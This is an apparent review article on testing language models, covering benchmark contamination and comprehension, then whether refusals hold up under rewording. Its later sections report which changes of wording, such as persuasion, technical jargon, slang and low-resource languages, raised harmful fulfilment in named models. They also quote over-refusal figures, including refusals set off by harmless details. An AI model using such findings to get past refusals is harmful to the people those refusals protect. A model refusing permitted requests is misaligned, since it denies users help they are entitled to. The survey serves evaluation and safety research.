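Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, did not seem to show the contrast between the datasets. With nouns removed, it kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis urge caution because this is one model tested on 400 items per task. With so few items, sampling error alone could move its MNLI figure by about 13 points either way.

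Grok and Mistral showed the smallest contrasts between MNLI and ANLI, but the scoring may also have hidden part of the contrast. Neither model provided answer scores, so the researchers could not centre their results, and centring raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's MNLI figure a great deal. Grok may be reasoning without relying on the usual cues, but on the new items it too did better with MNLI's style than without it.

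Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that tests of this kind measure the benchmark as much as the model. Understanding both sentences is enough for a high score on MNLI but not necessary, so a high score neither confirms nor refutes understanding. They recommend publishing a hypothesis-only result beside any claim of robustness. Their evidence against memorization is weaker for MNLI than for the new items, because they searched only for exact copies, in a dataset close but not identical to OLMo 3's training data.

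### Pairing equivalent and contradictory questions

Removal tests show how much of a score remains when the meaning is taken away. Another kind of control keeps the text readable but changes the right answer. In *LASTINGBENCH*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this for questions about long passages. GPT-4o wrote two new versions of each question. One paraphrased the original, and the other contradicted it, so the original answer should no longer be right. Models could answer "I don't know."

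The table shows results for HotpotQA, where answering a question takes facts from several documents. Lower is better in the fourth column.

| Model | Original question right | Equivalent question right | Old answer to contradictory question | Right without the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71% | 62% | 13% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 57% | 18% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 57% | 19% | 28% |
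| Qwen3-32B | 64% | 52% | 21% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 53% | 29% | 26% |
| Phi-4 | 57% | 62% | 34% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65% | 62% | 37% | 27% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60% | 63% | 40% | 37% |

The three models most robust to rewording (Phi-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen2.5-32B) also most often repeated the old answer when the question's meaning had changed. Across all eight models, the change in score after rewording correlates at about 0.8 with the share of old answers. The sample is small, and faulty rewrites could have affected both measures. But ranking these models by robustness alone would have put some of those least sensitive to changes in meaning at the top.

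Fang and colleagues treat it as a sign of leaked test data when a model does worse on equivalent questions, or when it answers correctly without the passage. Neither sign is reliable by itself. On another dataset, 2WikiMQA, Qwen3-8B fell from 83% to 50% when the questions were reworded, a drop they attribute to memory. Without the passages it got 27% right, about the same as Qwen2.5-32B, which lost nothing from rewording. A model may also answer without a passage because it knows the subject, as BioASQ shows.

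To fix this, the researchers rewrote the evidence so that the passage supported a new answer, for example by replacing "Dubai" with "Mars". GPT-4o's score on HotpotQA fell from 69% to 45%. A model that relied only on the passage should have followed the new text, although a sensible reader might also doubt a passage that placed a city's landmarks on Mars.

### Changing a single word

When an edit is smaller, a model's failure is harder to blame on the difficulty of the new text. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, took 50 published programming problems and replaced decisive words with their opposites, such as "max" with "min". They tested six models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran the resulting programs on the tests for the original problem. A program that passed solved the original problem and did not reflect the edit.

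The researchers count a program as adapted to the new meaning if it fails the old tests, and only 54% did. The true rate of adaptation was probably lower, because between 8% and 15% of programs failed even when the problem was unaltered, so some of the 54% were just wrong. The figure also averages over prompts with up to ten successive edits, and models reused the old solution less often as the edits accumulated. The three models marketed for their reasoning ability did no better than the others.

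The prompts kept the original function name, which favours the models' critics. A problem might ask for a minimum when the function's name referred to a maximum, and a programmer could reasonably wonder which was the mistake. With a neutral name, the share of old solutions fell from 46% to 34%.

In a separate test, Ismailov and Asanova deleted words from the prompt at random. They report that 85% of programs still passed after 90% of the prompt was gone, or 65% when the function had a neutral name. But they also describe each of the ten steps as deleting a tenth of the *remaining* words, which would leave about 35% of the prompt, so they may have deleted less than they say. Either way, it is more likely that the model recognised a published problem from its name than that it is robust to damaged descriptions.

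An answer key for the edited question removes the ambiguity about what failing the old test means. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tests 11 models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, each with a new right answer. The best models were almost perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants, often giving the standard solution when the puzzle no longer needed it. Such a test would catch a model that still gave seven crossings for the river puzzle when one was enough. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) uses the same idea to compare models with people. In the original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so the timing needs no special explanation.

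A model can memorize a method as well as an answer. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) altered 279 difficult mathematics problems so that the usual technique no longer worked. Every model's score fell, and many errors came from applying the usual technique anyway. Showing a model the original problem with its solution could make this mistake more common.

### A language invented for the test

These controls mostly detect when models rely on familiar patterns where they should not. Evidence that models can do more than follow such patterns requires a task where the patterns lead away from the right answer and the model still gets it right. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, September 2026) reports such a test. The researchers described invented languages to models in plain English, gave no examples of the output, and collected 50 responses to each task from GPT-4o,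 OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3 (with and without thinking mode).

Each of the three kinds of task opposes a different familiar pattern:

- **Stories.** The prompt lists letter pairs that are rare in English. In one condition they are the building blocks of a new language, and the model has to write a story in it. In another, the model sees the same list but has to write in ordinary English.
- **Double verbs.** The model adds an irrelevant second verb, ending in "-qw", to each main verb. A stricter version says that the two verbs must be unrelated in meaning, although verbs that appear close together in English usually are related.
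- **Translation.** The model translates between two invented systems that use the same endings differently. In the first, "-qw" marks the past and "-jx" the present, while in the second, "-jx" marks the past and "-qw" the future. Copying the endings therefore gives the wrong tense. A harder task, called dan-1, has about 17 rules, and its right answer shares no characters with the prompt.

In the story task, GPT-4o's typical output contained 0.2% rare pairs when it had only seen the list of pairs and 56.6% when it had to use them. Seeing the pairs in the prompt can't by itself explain that difference. But this measure doesn't check whether the story means anything, and a program that printed the listed pairs at random would score even higher. Llama 3, the only model without instruction tuning, showed no reliable difference between the two conditions.

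All the models chose less closely related verbs when instructed to. This is a better test than the story task because the instruction specifies a relation between meanings without giving particular words to copy.

The translations provide the strongest evidence because they have an answer key. Zimmerman and colleagues compared short character sequences in each response with those in the correct answer, scoring the overlap from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (a match). On dan-1, Qwen3 with thinking had a median score of 0.65 and sometimes produced the exact answer. GPT-4o's median was 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 both had medians of 0. On the easier translation, every model scored better than random strings.

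The researchers searched eight large training datasets for 19 distinctive strings from the tasks and found only one of them, in unrelated contexts. They could not search the training data for GPT-4o or Qwen3, but that data is very unlikely to have contained an exact answer to a newly invented 17-rule translation. An exact match is strong evidence against simple pattern coverage. Most people would struggle with dan-1 too, so a model's failure is only weak evidence against comprehension.

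Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the models make some use of meaning. The correct outputs are bizarre as English, and only someone who knows what the instructions mean could predict them. One clear success is enough to support this claim, because they are disputing the strong view that models can *never* get beyond surface statistics. They don't claim human-like understanding or even reasoning. They looked only at outputs, which can't reveal the models' internal representations, and performance collapsed as the required symbols became less familiar, much as it once did on rare ciphers.

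Their target, though, is an extreme position that few defenders of pattern coverage need to hold. The most demanding result also comes almost entirely from one model that writes out its reasoning before answering. That result shows that a language model can follow the meaning of unfamiliar instructions, but it doesn't show that models usually do so on ordinary questions, where a shortcut is often available.

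### Reading robustness and sensitivity together

The table below combines the two measurements. Sensitivity here means giving the *new* right answer after the meaning changes, not just a different answer. The examples use the June question.

| Robustness | Sensitivity | Example | Most likely reading | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | "May" in every spelling and wording, "July" when "before" becomes "after" | The model uses the meaning, at least on this kind of question | Whether the result holds on newly written questions, since a model can memorise both versions of a famous one |
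| High | Low | "May" in every spelling and wording, and still "May" after the change | A shortcut, a remembered answer or prior knowledge | How much of the score remains without the passage or the key words |
| Low | High | "May" and "July" on clean text, errors on misspelled text | The model understands the question but has trouble reading the altered form | Whether it succeeds after first writing out a clean copy |
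| Low | Low | "May" on the original wording only, errors on rewordings and on the "after" question | Dependence on the exact wording, or guessing if the clean score is also poor | The clean score against chance, and whether repeated runs of the same prompt agree |

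## Testing whether refusals survive the same changes of wording

The earlier tests check whether a model answers questions correctly, and refusal tests check whether it declines harmful requests. It should decline them even when someone misspells, rewords or translates them, so these tests can help show whether its decision depends on what a request means or on how it looks.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

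Researchers start with a set of requests that a model should decline. They send each one to the model and have a judge, usually another language model, label the reply. Then they do the same with altered versions of the requests and compare the labels.

In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) count a reply as *fulfilment* if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the request, even if it opens with an apology or a warning. Any other reply, including nonsense, counts as refusal. They measured how well automatic judges agreed with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance much as the retained share R corrects accuracy for guessing. Searching replies for typical refusal phrases scored 0.37. A small language model trained on 2,640 human judgements scored 0.81, about the same as much larger models.

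A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests in every wording, so a tester also has to count refusals of harmless requests, known as over-refusal. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97% of a set of biology research prompts and Mistral Large 3 refused fewer than 1%. That difference doesn't by itself show that Claude was more careful, because it also refused 92% of the harmless prompts in the set. There were only 12 harmless prompts, each sent five times, so the 92% figure is uncertain.

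Many researchers measure over-refusal with XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that look risky and 200 unsafe ones built on the same templates. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that such tests mainly evaluate each prompt separately. They measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, but not whether rewording a request would change the model's decision.

### SORRY-Bench and its twenty changes

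Xie and colleagues collected 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories, and wrote each one as a plain instruction. They then made 20 altered versions of every request, or 8,800 in all. They tested 56 models on the originals but only eight on the altered versions, because of the computing required.

Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 fulfilled under 10% of the original requests, while eight of the models fulfilled more than half. Some of this variation reflects policy rather than failure. For example, the categories include legal advice, which most of the models gave. A model's change from its own original rate is therefore more informative than its rank. The table gives Xie and colleagues' results for most of the changes of wording, averaged over the eight models.

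| Kind of change | Average change in fulfilment, in points | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased as a question | −4 | −13 to +2 |
| Slang | +1 | −11 to +12 |
| Misspelling | +3 | −2 to +12 |
| Uncommon dialect | +5 | −4 to +14 |
| Chinese or French | +6 | −3 to +15 |
| Technical terms | +14 | +8 to +19 |
| Malayalam, Tamil or Marathi | +4 | −58 to +60 |
| Encoding (four kinds) | −33 | −68 to +16 |
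| Persuasion (five kinds) | +38 | 0 to +67 |

Misspelling and slang made little difference on average. With 440 requests and one reply to each, a change of up to about five points for a single model could be chance. Most of the misspelling results fall within that margin, but GPT-4o's rise of 12 points under slang is outside it.

Persuasion had by far the largest effect, but a persuasive version adds arguments or claims to the request instead of only rewording it, so a model that responds to it may be reading the text well. Using technical terms is closer to a true rewording, and it raised fulfilment in all eight models.

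The average change for the three Indian languages was small because increases in some models offset decreases in others. Fulfilment rose by 20 to 60 points in four models and fell by 20 to 58 points in three others, which struggled with these languages. GPT-4o stayed within four points of its original rate. Encoding lowered fulfilment in almost every case because most models could not read the requests or produced nonsense, which counts as refusal.

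### The same changes on newer models

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) ran the 20 changes on 17 systems: three commercial models, six small open ones, and four sizes of Qwen3 tested both with and without thinking mode. The table gives fulfilment rates for five of them. "Highest" is the rate under whichever change produced the most fulfilment.

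| Model | Original | Average of 20 | Highest | Writing styles | Persuasion | Encoding | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0% | 13.4% | 26.1% | 19.3% | 17.0% | 4.7% | 9.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2% | 19.7% | 57.6% | 19.9% | 45.1% | 0.8% | 9.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2% | 21.0% | 58.5% | 23.6% | 47.9% | 0.8% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.2% | 38.0% | 94.3% | 34.2% | 88.4% | 2.5% | 20.6% |
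| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.6% | 44.4% | 94.4% | 39.0% | 88.0% | 1.8% | 41.3% |

GPT-5.5 did worst under slang, where it fulfilled 26.1% of requests, about 40 more requests than in their original form. Under the other five writing styles, which include misspelling, it averaged about 18%, close to the original rate. The highest of 20 results is always partly luck, but chance alone would seldom produce a rise of nine points. Latif and colleagues warn that the original and altered runs may have used different settings. The other four models in the table each had their highest rate under a persuasive version.

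The encoding figures look reassuring but mean very little, because the researchers ran every reply to an encoded request through a decoder before judging it, whether or not the model had replied in code. Suppose someone sends the June question in a cipher that moves each letter one place forward, and the model replies "May" in plain English. The decoder moves each letter back and produces "Lzx", which a judge would call nonsense. The decoder would also garble a harmful answer in plain English, so that answer would count as safe. A reply from a model that could not read the request would count as safe too.

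These near-zero rates pull down the averages. Claude Opus 4.8 appears slightly safer on altered requests (21.0%) than on the originals (23.2%), but its average rises to 26.0% without the four encodings. Without them, Claude Sonnet 5 averages 24.4%, compared with 18.2% on the originals, and GPT-5.5 averages 15.6%, still a little below its original rate. The translation figures may also be too low, because the researchers used a small program to translate replies back into English and gave it only the first 3,000 characters of each.

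The choice of judge matters more than most of the changes in wording. GPT-5.5 fulfilled 17.0% of the original requests according to SORRY-Bench's own judge, but 3.4% according to Claude Haiku 4.5, which applied a different rule. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters ranked as safer than all three commercial models under the first judge but less safe than all three under the second. In the second count, Latif and colleagues recorded 91 of GPT-5.5's 440 replies as safe without judging any text, because the replies were empty or blocked by the provider. A low fulfillment rate can therefore reflect a filter around the model rather than the model's own refusals.

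### Individual requests that flip

Zhou and colleagues tested whether decisions on individual requests flip by presenting each of 370 harmful requests in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect phrasing. They used no typos, slang or ciphers. The requests concerned physical harm, cyber-abuse, fraud and violent crime.

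Five models received the same texts at temperature zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each reply refused the request and, separately, whether it gave usable harmful content. On 185 replies, its judgements of harmful content agreed with a human annotator's with a kappa of 0.86.

On average, the five models replied unsafely to 12.4% of the original requests. Averages for the altered forms ranged from 7.9% to 12.5%. Zhou and colleagues compared each altered form with the original for each model, and only six of the 20 comparisons showed a reliable difference. Five were decreases in unsafe replies. The one increase was in GPT-4o-mini, which replied unsafely to 13.5% of the Chinese translations, up from 7.6% of the originals.

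Refusals and unsafe answers could fall together. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 71.4% of the original requests and 58.6% of the Chinese ones, but its unsafe answers also fell, from 14.9% to 7.8%. At least a third of its Chinese replies were neither refusals nor usable help. A limit of 256 tokens per reply may have cut some of them off before they reached anything harmful. A tester who recorded only refusals would have concluded that translation made this model less safe.

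The results for individual requests are less stable than the averages:

| Model | Unsafe in the original form | Unsafe in the worst single form | Unsafe in at least one form | Safe originally, unsafe in another form | Harmless prompts newly declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% | 14.0% |
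| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 6.2% | 18.0% |

Between 5% and 13% of all 370 requests received a safe reply in their original form and an unsafe one in some other form. Among only the requests that a model handled safely in their original form, the share was between 6% and 15%.

Random variation is a poor explanation for the flips in GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, since neither model gave any newly unsafe replies in the repeated runs described earlier. Zhou and colleagues did not repeat the test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the most flips.

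The repeated runs are also evidence against random errors by the judge, since such errors should have produced some flips in those runs too. They can't rule out errors tied to a particular form, such as misjudging replies in Chinese. The human check makes a large error of that kind unlikely, since agreement on unsafe replies was 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for mixed text, compared with 0.92 for English.

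Changes in meaning don't explain much either. The judge found that 92% to 94% of the paraphrased, translated and mixed requests kept their intent, but only 82% of the indirect ones did. Excluding the versions that did not keep their intent lowered the share of requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered unsafely in at least one form from 27.8% to 25.9%, and made no difference for GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3.

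The failures overlapped a good deal. If each form had failed independently, between 26% and 58% of requests would have received an unsafe answer in at least one form, about twice what Zhou and colleagues found. On average, testing one form found 53% of the requests that a model answered unsafely in any of the five, and testing three found 85%. These figures apply only to this set of forms, three of which came from the same translation software. With a set that included slang and misspellings, it might take more forms to find the same share.

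The same changes also made models decline harmless requests. Zhou and colleagues altered XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, and models answered between 6% and 18% of them in their original form but refused them in an altered one. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, these switches to refusal were more common than switches to unsafe answers. Rewording therefore seems to make decisions less stable in both directions rather than only weakening safety. This may be because some requests are close to a model's borderline between helping and declining, so a small change in wording can change the decision.

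The comparison between the two directions is rough because the harmless and harmful prompts cover different topics and the repeated runs used only harmful ones. Matched pairs would allow a better comparison, and Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) made them in *DUAL-Bench* by replacing the harmful terms in 1,200 instructions with harmless ones while keeping the structure. They displayed the instructions in images and asked models only to describe what they saw. GPT-4.1 declined to describe 70% of the images with harmful text and fewer than 1% of the matched harmless ones, so the structure of the instructions cannot explain the difference.

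### Refusals that follow harmless details

Safety training can teach a model to associate refusal with the wrong parts of a request. A harmful request usually contains harmless details, such as an everyday object or an ordinary action. If a model sees these details mainly in requests it learns to decline, it can start using them to decide when to refuse.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this on an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 that seldom refuses anything. They trained it on harmful requests paired with refusals. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each request to remove the harm but keep the harmless details, and measured how often the trained model refused these rewritten requests. Further rewrites were progressively less like the originals.

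| Harmless test request | Before training | Trained only on refusals | Trained on refusals and ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm removed, other details kept | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| The same, paraphrased | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Up to one detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Any details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

We can learn little from the results for training only on refusals, since a model with no other examples might decline almost anything. The last column is more useful: paraphrasing lowered refusals by less than one point, while dropping details lowered them by 26 points, so the model was responding to the harmless content of the requests rather than their exact wording.

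This makes stable refusals weaker evidence of comprehension. The details that triggered refusal here would also remain when a harmful request is paraphrased. A model could therefore refuse every wording of the request without recognising what makes it harmful, much as a model that responds only to the word "June" can answer "May" every time. The control is to remove the harm and keep everything else, and this model usually still refused.

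Xue and colleagues then used such harmless rewrites as training examples. A model trained on refusals and about 22,000 general examples declined 96% of ordinary school mathematics problems, but when 248 of the rewrites replaced the general examples, it declined only 1%. Refusals on a set of general requests fell from 57% to 21%, still above the 5% the model had declined before any safety training. However, the share of SORRY-Bench requests that the model failed to refuse rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

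The researchers detected refusals by searching for key phrases, a method that agreed poorly with human judgments in SORRY-Bench, so the exact rates are doubtful. The models were small, and their safety training was brief. The experiment shows that harmless details in a request can trigger refusals, but not how often this happens in commercial models, whose developers may already train them on many similar harmless requests.

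### Training for stable refusals

Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) found in *PSYCHOSAFE* that a model can learn to keep refusing across many wordings. They wanted refusals that support the person asking, for example by suggesting a helpline. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 7,019 examples about suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons and violence, with replies based on 14 handwritten ones. They then tested it on 403 SORRY-Bench requests that were not in the training data, and on 19 of the 20 changes of wording, leaving out only the question form.

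| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Original requests fulfilled | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Altered requests fulfilled, average | 25.4% | 0.0% |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts declined | 59.0% | 17.0% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts declined | 13.2% | 3.6% |

Over three set-ups, the judge marked only nine of 22,971 replies to altered requests as fulfilment, and those nine were garbled text or faulty translations. The first two rows therefore suggest almost perfect safety in every wording, but the trained model declined far fewer of XSTest's unsafe prompts than before. It also declined fewer harmless prompts, so it had not simply learned to decline everything.

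Barmina and colleagues conclude that the training generalized poorly beyond its five topics. That may explain part of the gap, but the model also fulfilled none of the requests in SORRY-Bench, whose 44 categories go well beyond those topics. The scoring rules may explain some of the gap too. SORRY-Bench's judge checks for harmful help, while the XSTest score counts refusals, so a vague, supportive reply that neither helps nor clearly declines would count as safe on SORRY-Bench and could count as unsafe on XSTest. The trained model did tend to give generic replies, and its relevance scores fell. Either way, stability across 19 changes did not predict how the model would behave on a different set of unsafe prompts.

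The researchers also tried giving the original model a long instruction describing the supportive style, without further training. It then declined 78.5% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, up from 59.0%, but also 24.0% of the harmless ones, up from 13.2%. The share of altered SORRY-Bench requests it fulfilled fell only from 25.4% to 19.0%.

Latif and colleagues got a broad improvement from far less data. They trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, on 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests. Its average fulfilment rate over the 20 changes fell from 29.0% to 14.3%, and its highest rate under any one change fell from 58.8% to 23.4%. But they did not test separately for over-refusal, so some of the gain may come from the model declining more requests of every sort.

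None of this training directly rewarded a model for treating different wordings alike. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) added such a reward when training *guard models*, separate programs that check a chatbot's replies and give each one a safety score between 0 and 1. These scores can depend heavily on wording. One guard model gave 0.98 to "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" but 0.41, which counts as unsafe, to "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations."

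Pinneri and Louizos paraphrased chatbot replies, chose one target score p̂ for each set of paraphrases, and trained the guard model to bring every score pᵢ in the set closer to it by minimising

L = (1/n) Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂|

Training towards the average score of a set of paraphrases made the models very consistent, but partly by pushing scores towards "safe", and accuracy on a separate safety test fell. This is the always-"May" problem again, and here it could let harmful replies through. The researchers got better results with a more cautious target. If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, for example, the target stays near the lower scores.

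They tried this on six guard models and measured how often at least one paraphrase reversed the original label. They averaged this rate over replies first scored as clearly unsafe, ambiguous and clearly safe, and the average fell in all six models. It fell from 45% to 25% for the larger LLaMA Guard model and from 35% to 7% for the smaller ShieldGemma model. Accuracy rose by one to three points in five of the models and barely changed in the sixth, so the models did not become more consistent just by drifting towards one label.

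The training carried over only partly to styles the models had not practised, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. In all six guard models, replies confidently labelled unsafe became less likely to be relabelled safe after rewording, which is the more dangerous mistake. Reversals of confident safe labels became more common in three models and less common in the other three. In the larger Granite Guardian model they rose from 19% to 27%, which would mean more false alarms.

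Training for stability under paraphrase can therefore help, at least for programs that check replies. Pinneri and Louizos did not test whether it also makes a chatbot's own refusals more stable when users reword their requests.

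## Whether competence on altered text predicts safe behaviour on it

To refuse a misspelled request because of its meaning, a model must first work out the meaning. This suggests a prediction: if a model understands a harmful request in an altered form, it should refuse it about as often as it refuses the original. In symbols,

P(refuses | understands, altered form) ≈ P(refuses | understands, original form)

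SORRY-Bench and the five-form test by Zhou and colleagues recorded how models replied but not whether they understood the requests, so neither can show whether competence on altered text predicts safe behaviour. Testing this requires a *comprehension probe*, a separate question that shows whether the model understood the request. Combining the probe with the reply gives four cases. A model may understand a request and refuse it, or understand it and help anyway. If it doesn't understand, it may refuse because something in the text looks suspicious, or it may answer, usefully or not.

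### Recognising a harm and helping anyway

*Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) measured all four cases for nine models. Its benchmark, STOU, has 2,902 harmful requests to an assistant in smart glasses. Each is a spoken question with a few seconds of video showing what the wearer sees. The researchers separately asked the models what the user wanted to do, whether it could cause harm and, if so, to whom, how and with what result. A request counted as understood only if the model named the right action and scored at least 3 out of 5 for its account of the harm. GPT-4.1 judged these answers and agreed well with human reviewers.

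The table gives percentages of all requests, except in the last two columns, which give refusal rates within the understood and misunderstood requests.

| Model | Understood, refused | Understood, answered | Not understood, refused | Not understood, answered | Refusal rate if understood | Refusal rate if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 72.9 | 9.9 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 88% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.1 | 35.6 | 7.2 | 22.1 | 50% | 25% |
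| Gemma 4 E4B | 30.0 | 17.7 | 15.6 | 36.7 | 63% | 30% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 16.8 | 23.5 | 15.8 | 43.9 | 42% | 26% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 15.5 | 35.6 | 7.2 | 41.7 | 30% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 13.9 | 33.0 | 9.5 | 43.6 | 30% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 7.2 | 24.0 | 6.2 | 62.6 | 23% | 9% |
| Baichuan 1.5 | 7.1 | 12.8 | 26.7 | 53.4 | 36% | 33% |
| VITA-1.5 | 4.3 | 9.4 | 21.7 | 64.5 | 31% | 25% |

Together, the models refused 50.2% of the requests they understood and 24.4% of the rest. The pooled figures overstate the benefit of understanding because Muse Spark understood the most requests and refused the most. Within individual models, the refusal rate was on average 16 percentage points higher for understood requests, though the difference was only 2 points in Baichuan.

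The models answered the other half of the requests they understood. When a user asked about secretly recording someone, Gemini correctly identified the aim, the person affected and the loss of privacy, but still gave practical advice. Han and colleagues asked about harm directly, which may partly explain this result. A model that can name a harm when asked may not consider it while answering an ordinary request.

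The probe also tests two abilities at once: understanding the request and recognising the danger. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B named the right action for 75% of requests but the right harm for only 37%, so it usually understood the request but missed the danger. VITA-1.5 named the right action only 34% of the time. For risks to the wearer, models often labelled the request harmless, which could reflect an allowance for personal choice as much as a failure of comprehension.

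STOU contains no misspelled or reworded versions of its requests. It shows that, even on unaltered text, a model's understanding of a harm only loosely predicts whether it refuses. Any prediction of safe behaviour from competence on altered text relies on that loose link.

### When failing to understand looks like safety

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, altered harmful requests by translating them. They gave ten models 296 requests in English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Each request came with the address of a web page that directly supported the harmful aim. The model could use a tool to fetch the page, which stayed in English, before replying. GPT-4o judged whether the reply was harmful. In the table, "others" means the last four languages, which have much less text on the web.

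| Models | Pages fetched: English | Chinese and Hindi | Others | Harmful replies after fetching: English | Chinese and Hindi | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four open, 3–14 billion parameters | 62% | 76% | 92% | 64% | 58% | 53% |
| Two open, 27–31 billion | 33% | 41% | 40% | 56% | 64% | 63% |
| Four commercial | 39% | 44% | 71% | 47% | 67% | 61% |

The small models gave fewer harmful replies outside English, but this seems to reflect poor comprehension rather than greater safety. In the comprehension probe, the models had to summarise the goal of each request in English and label its intent, without using any tool. The small models succeeded on 99.2% of the English requests but on only 10.0% to 48.4% in the four lower-resource languages, depending on the language. The larger and commercial models succeeded on 60.1% to 94.7%.

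Nawal and colleagues then split the small models' results by whether the model had understood the translated request, leaving out requests about copyright. For understood requests, the rate of harmful replies was 67.9% in English and 71.0% in the lower-resource languages. For misunderstood requests, it fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7%. The apparent gain in safety therefore came from requests the models misunderstood. The models still gave harmful replies to more than half of these, which they could do by repeating material from the harmful English page they had been given.

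An audit of harmless replies supports the same conclusion. In this experiment the request was in English and the model had to answer in the language of a translated page. Of 200 harmless replies by small models in Chinese or Hindi, 40.0% were genuine refusals, while 51.5% cited the language as the problem or failed to give a usable answer. In Igbo and Swahili combined, 17.9% were genuine refusals and 79.2% were failures of these kinds. For the larger and commercial models, genuine refusals made up at least 70% of harmless replies in every language. A language model assigned the categories and no human checked them. Some vague replies may also have been deliberate, and not counting them as failures lowers the Chinese and Hindi figure from 51.5% to 34.5%.

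The commercial models understood far more, and they became less safe outside English. They fetched the page and gave a harmful reply in 17.7% of cases in English and in 28.2% to 55.3% of cases in the other languages. On requests for which each model had already fetched a page when asked in English, harmful replies still rose from 45.2% to between 66.0% and 83.9%, so a different mix of fetched pages doesn't explain the rise.

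When a harmless request asked only for a summary of the page, the commercial models fetched the page about 95% of the time in both English and Igbo. With harmful requests, they left it unfetched 60.9% of the time in English and 26.7% in Igbo. Translation therefore barely changed the models' willingness and ability to use the tool, but it more than halved how often they held back from harmful requests. However, asking for a summary is simpler than most of the harmful requests, so a model could understand the harmless Igbo and still misunderstand the harmful Igbo. The models also date from 2025, and no native speakers checked the translated requests. Limiting the Igbo comparison to translations that passed the strictest automatic check reduced the average rise in fetching across all ten models from 27.5 points to 23.3.

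### Somali and ten other African languages

Counting only refusals can give the opposite impression, that safety has collapsed. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave four open models 100 harmful requests in English and in Somali, and sorted the replies into refusals, harmful help and unclear replies. Dahir also labelled their answers to 50 harmless Somali requests to see whether the models could use the language at all.

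| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Somali | Harmful help, Somali | Unclear, Somali | Helpful answers to harmless Somali requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 7% | 12% | 81% | 2% |
| Aya-23-8B | 83% | 5% | 4% | 91% | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 25% | 4% | 71% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 60% | 10% | 30% | 32% |

Refusals fell by 40 to 93 percentage points, but most of the replies that replaced them were in the wrong language, off topic or unclear. Aya gave harmful help less often in Somali than in English, where it did so for 17 of the 100 requests. Gemma was the only model with much ability in Somali, and it produced all nine of the harmful replies that Dahir judged to be coherent Somali. It had refused every English request, so the one model that could partly read the Somali versions did become less safe. Its refusal rate fell from 100% to 60% overall, but only to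 86% among clear replies.

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same confusion in ten African languages and calls it "incidental non-assistance", meaning that the model fails to help because its reply is poor, not because it recognised a danger. GPT-5.6 Sol scored replies from 0 to 100 for safety and for language quality. Between English and the African languages, GPT-5.6 Luna's safety score fell by 2 points and its language score by 13, while Llama 3.1 8B's scores fell by 44 and 66. Across all ten models tested, the two losses correlate at about 0.87. Because GPT-5.6 Sol gave both scores, clumsy writing may have lowered the safety scores too, but the pattern fits the results from Somali.

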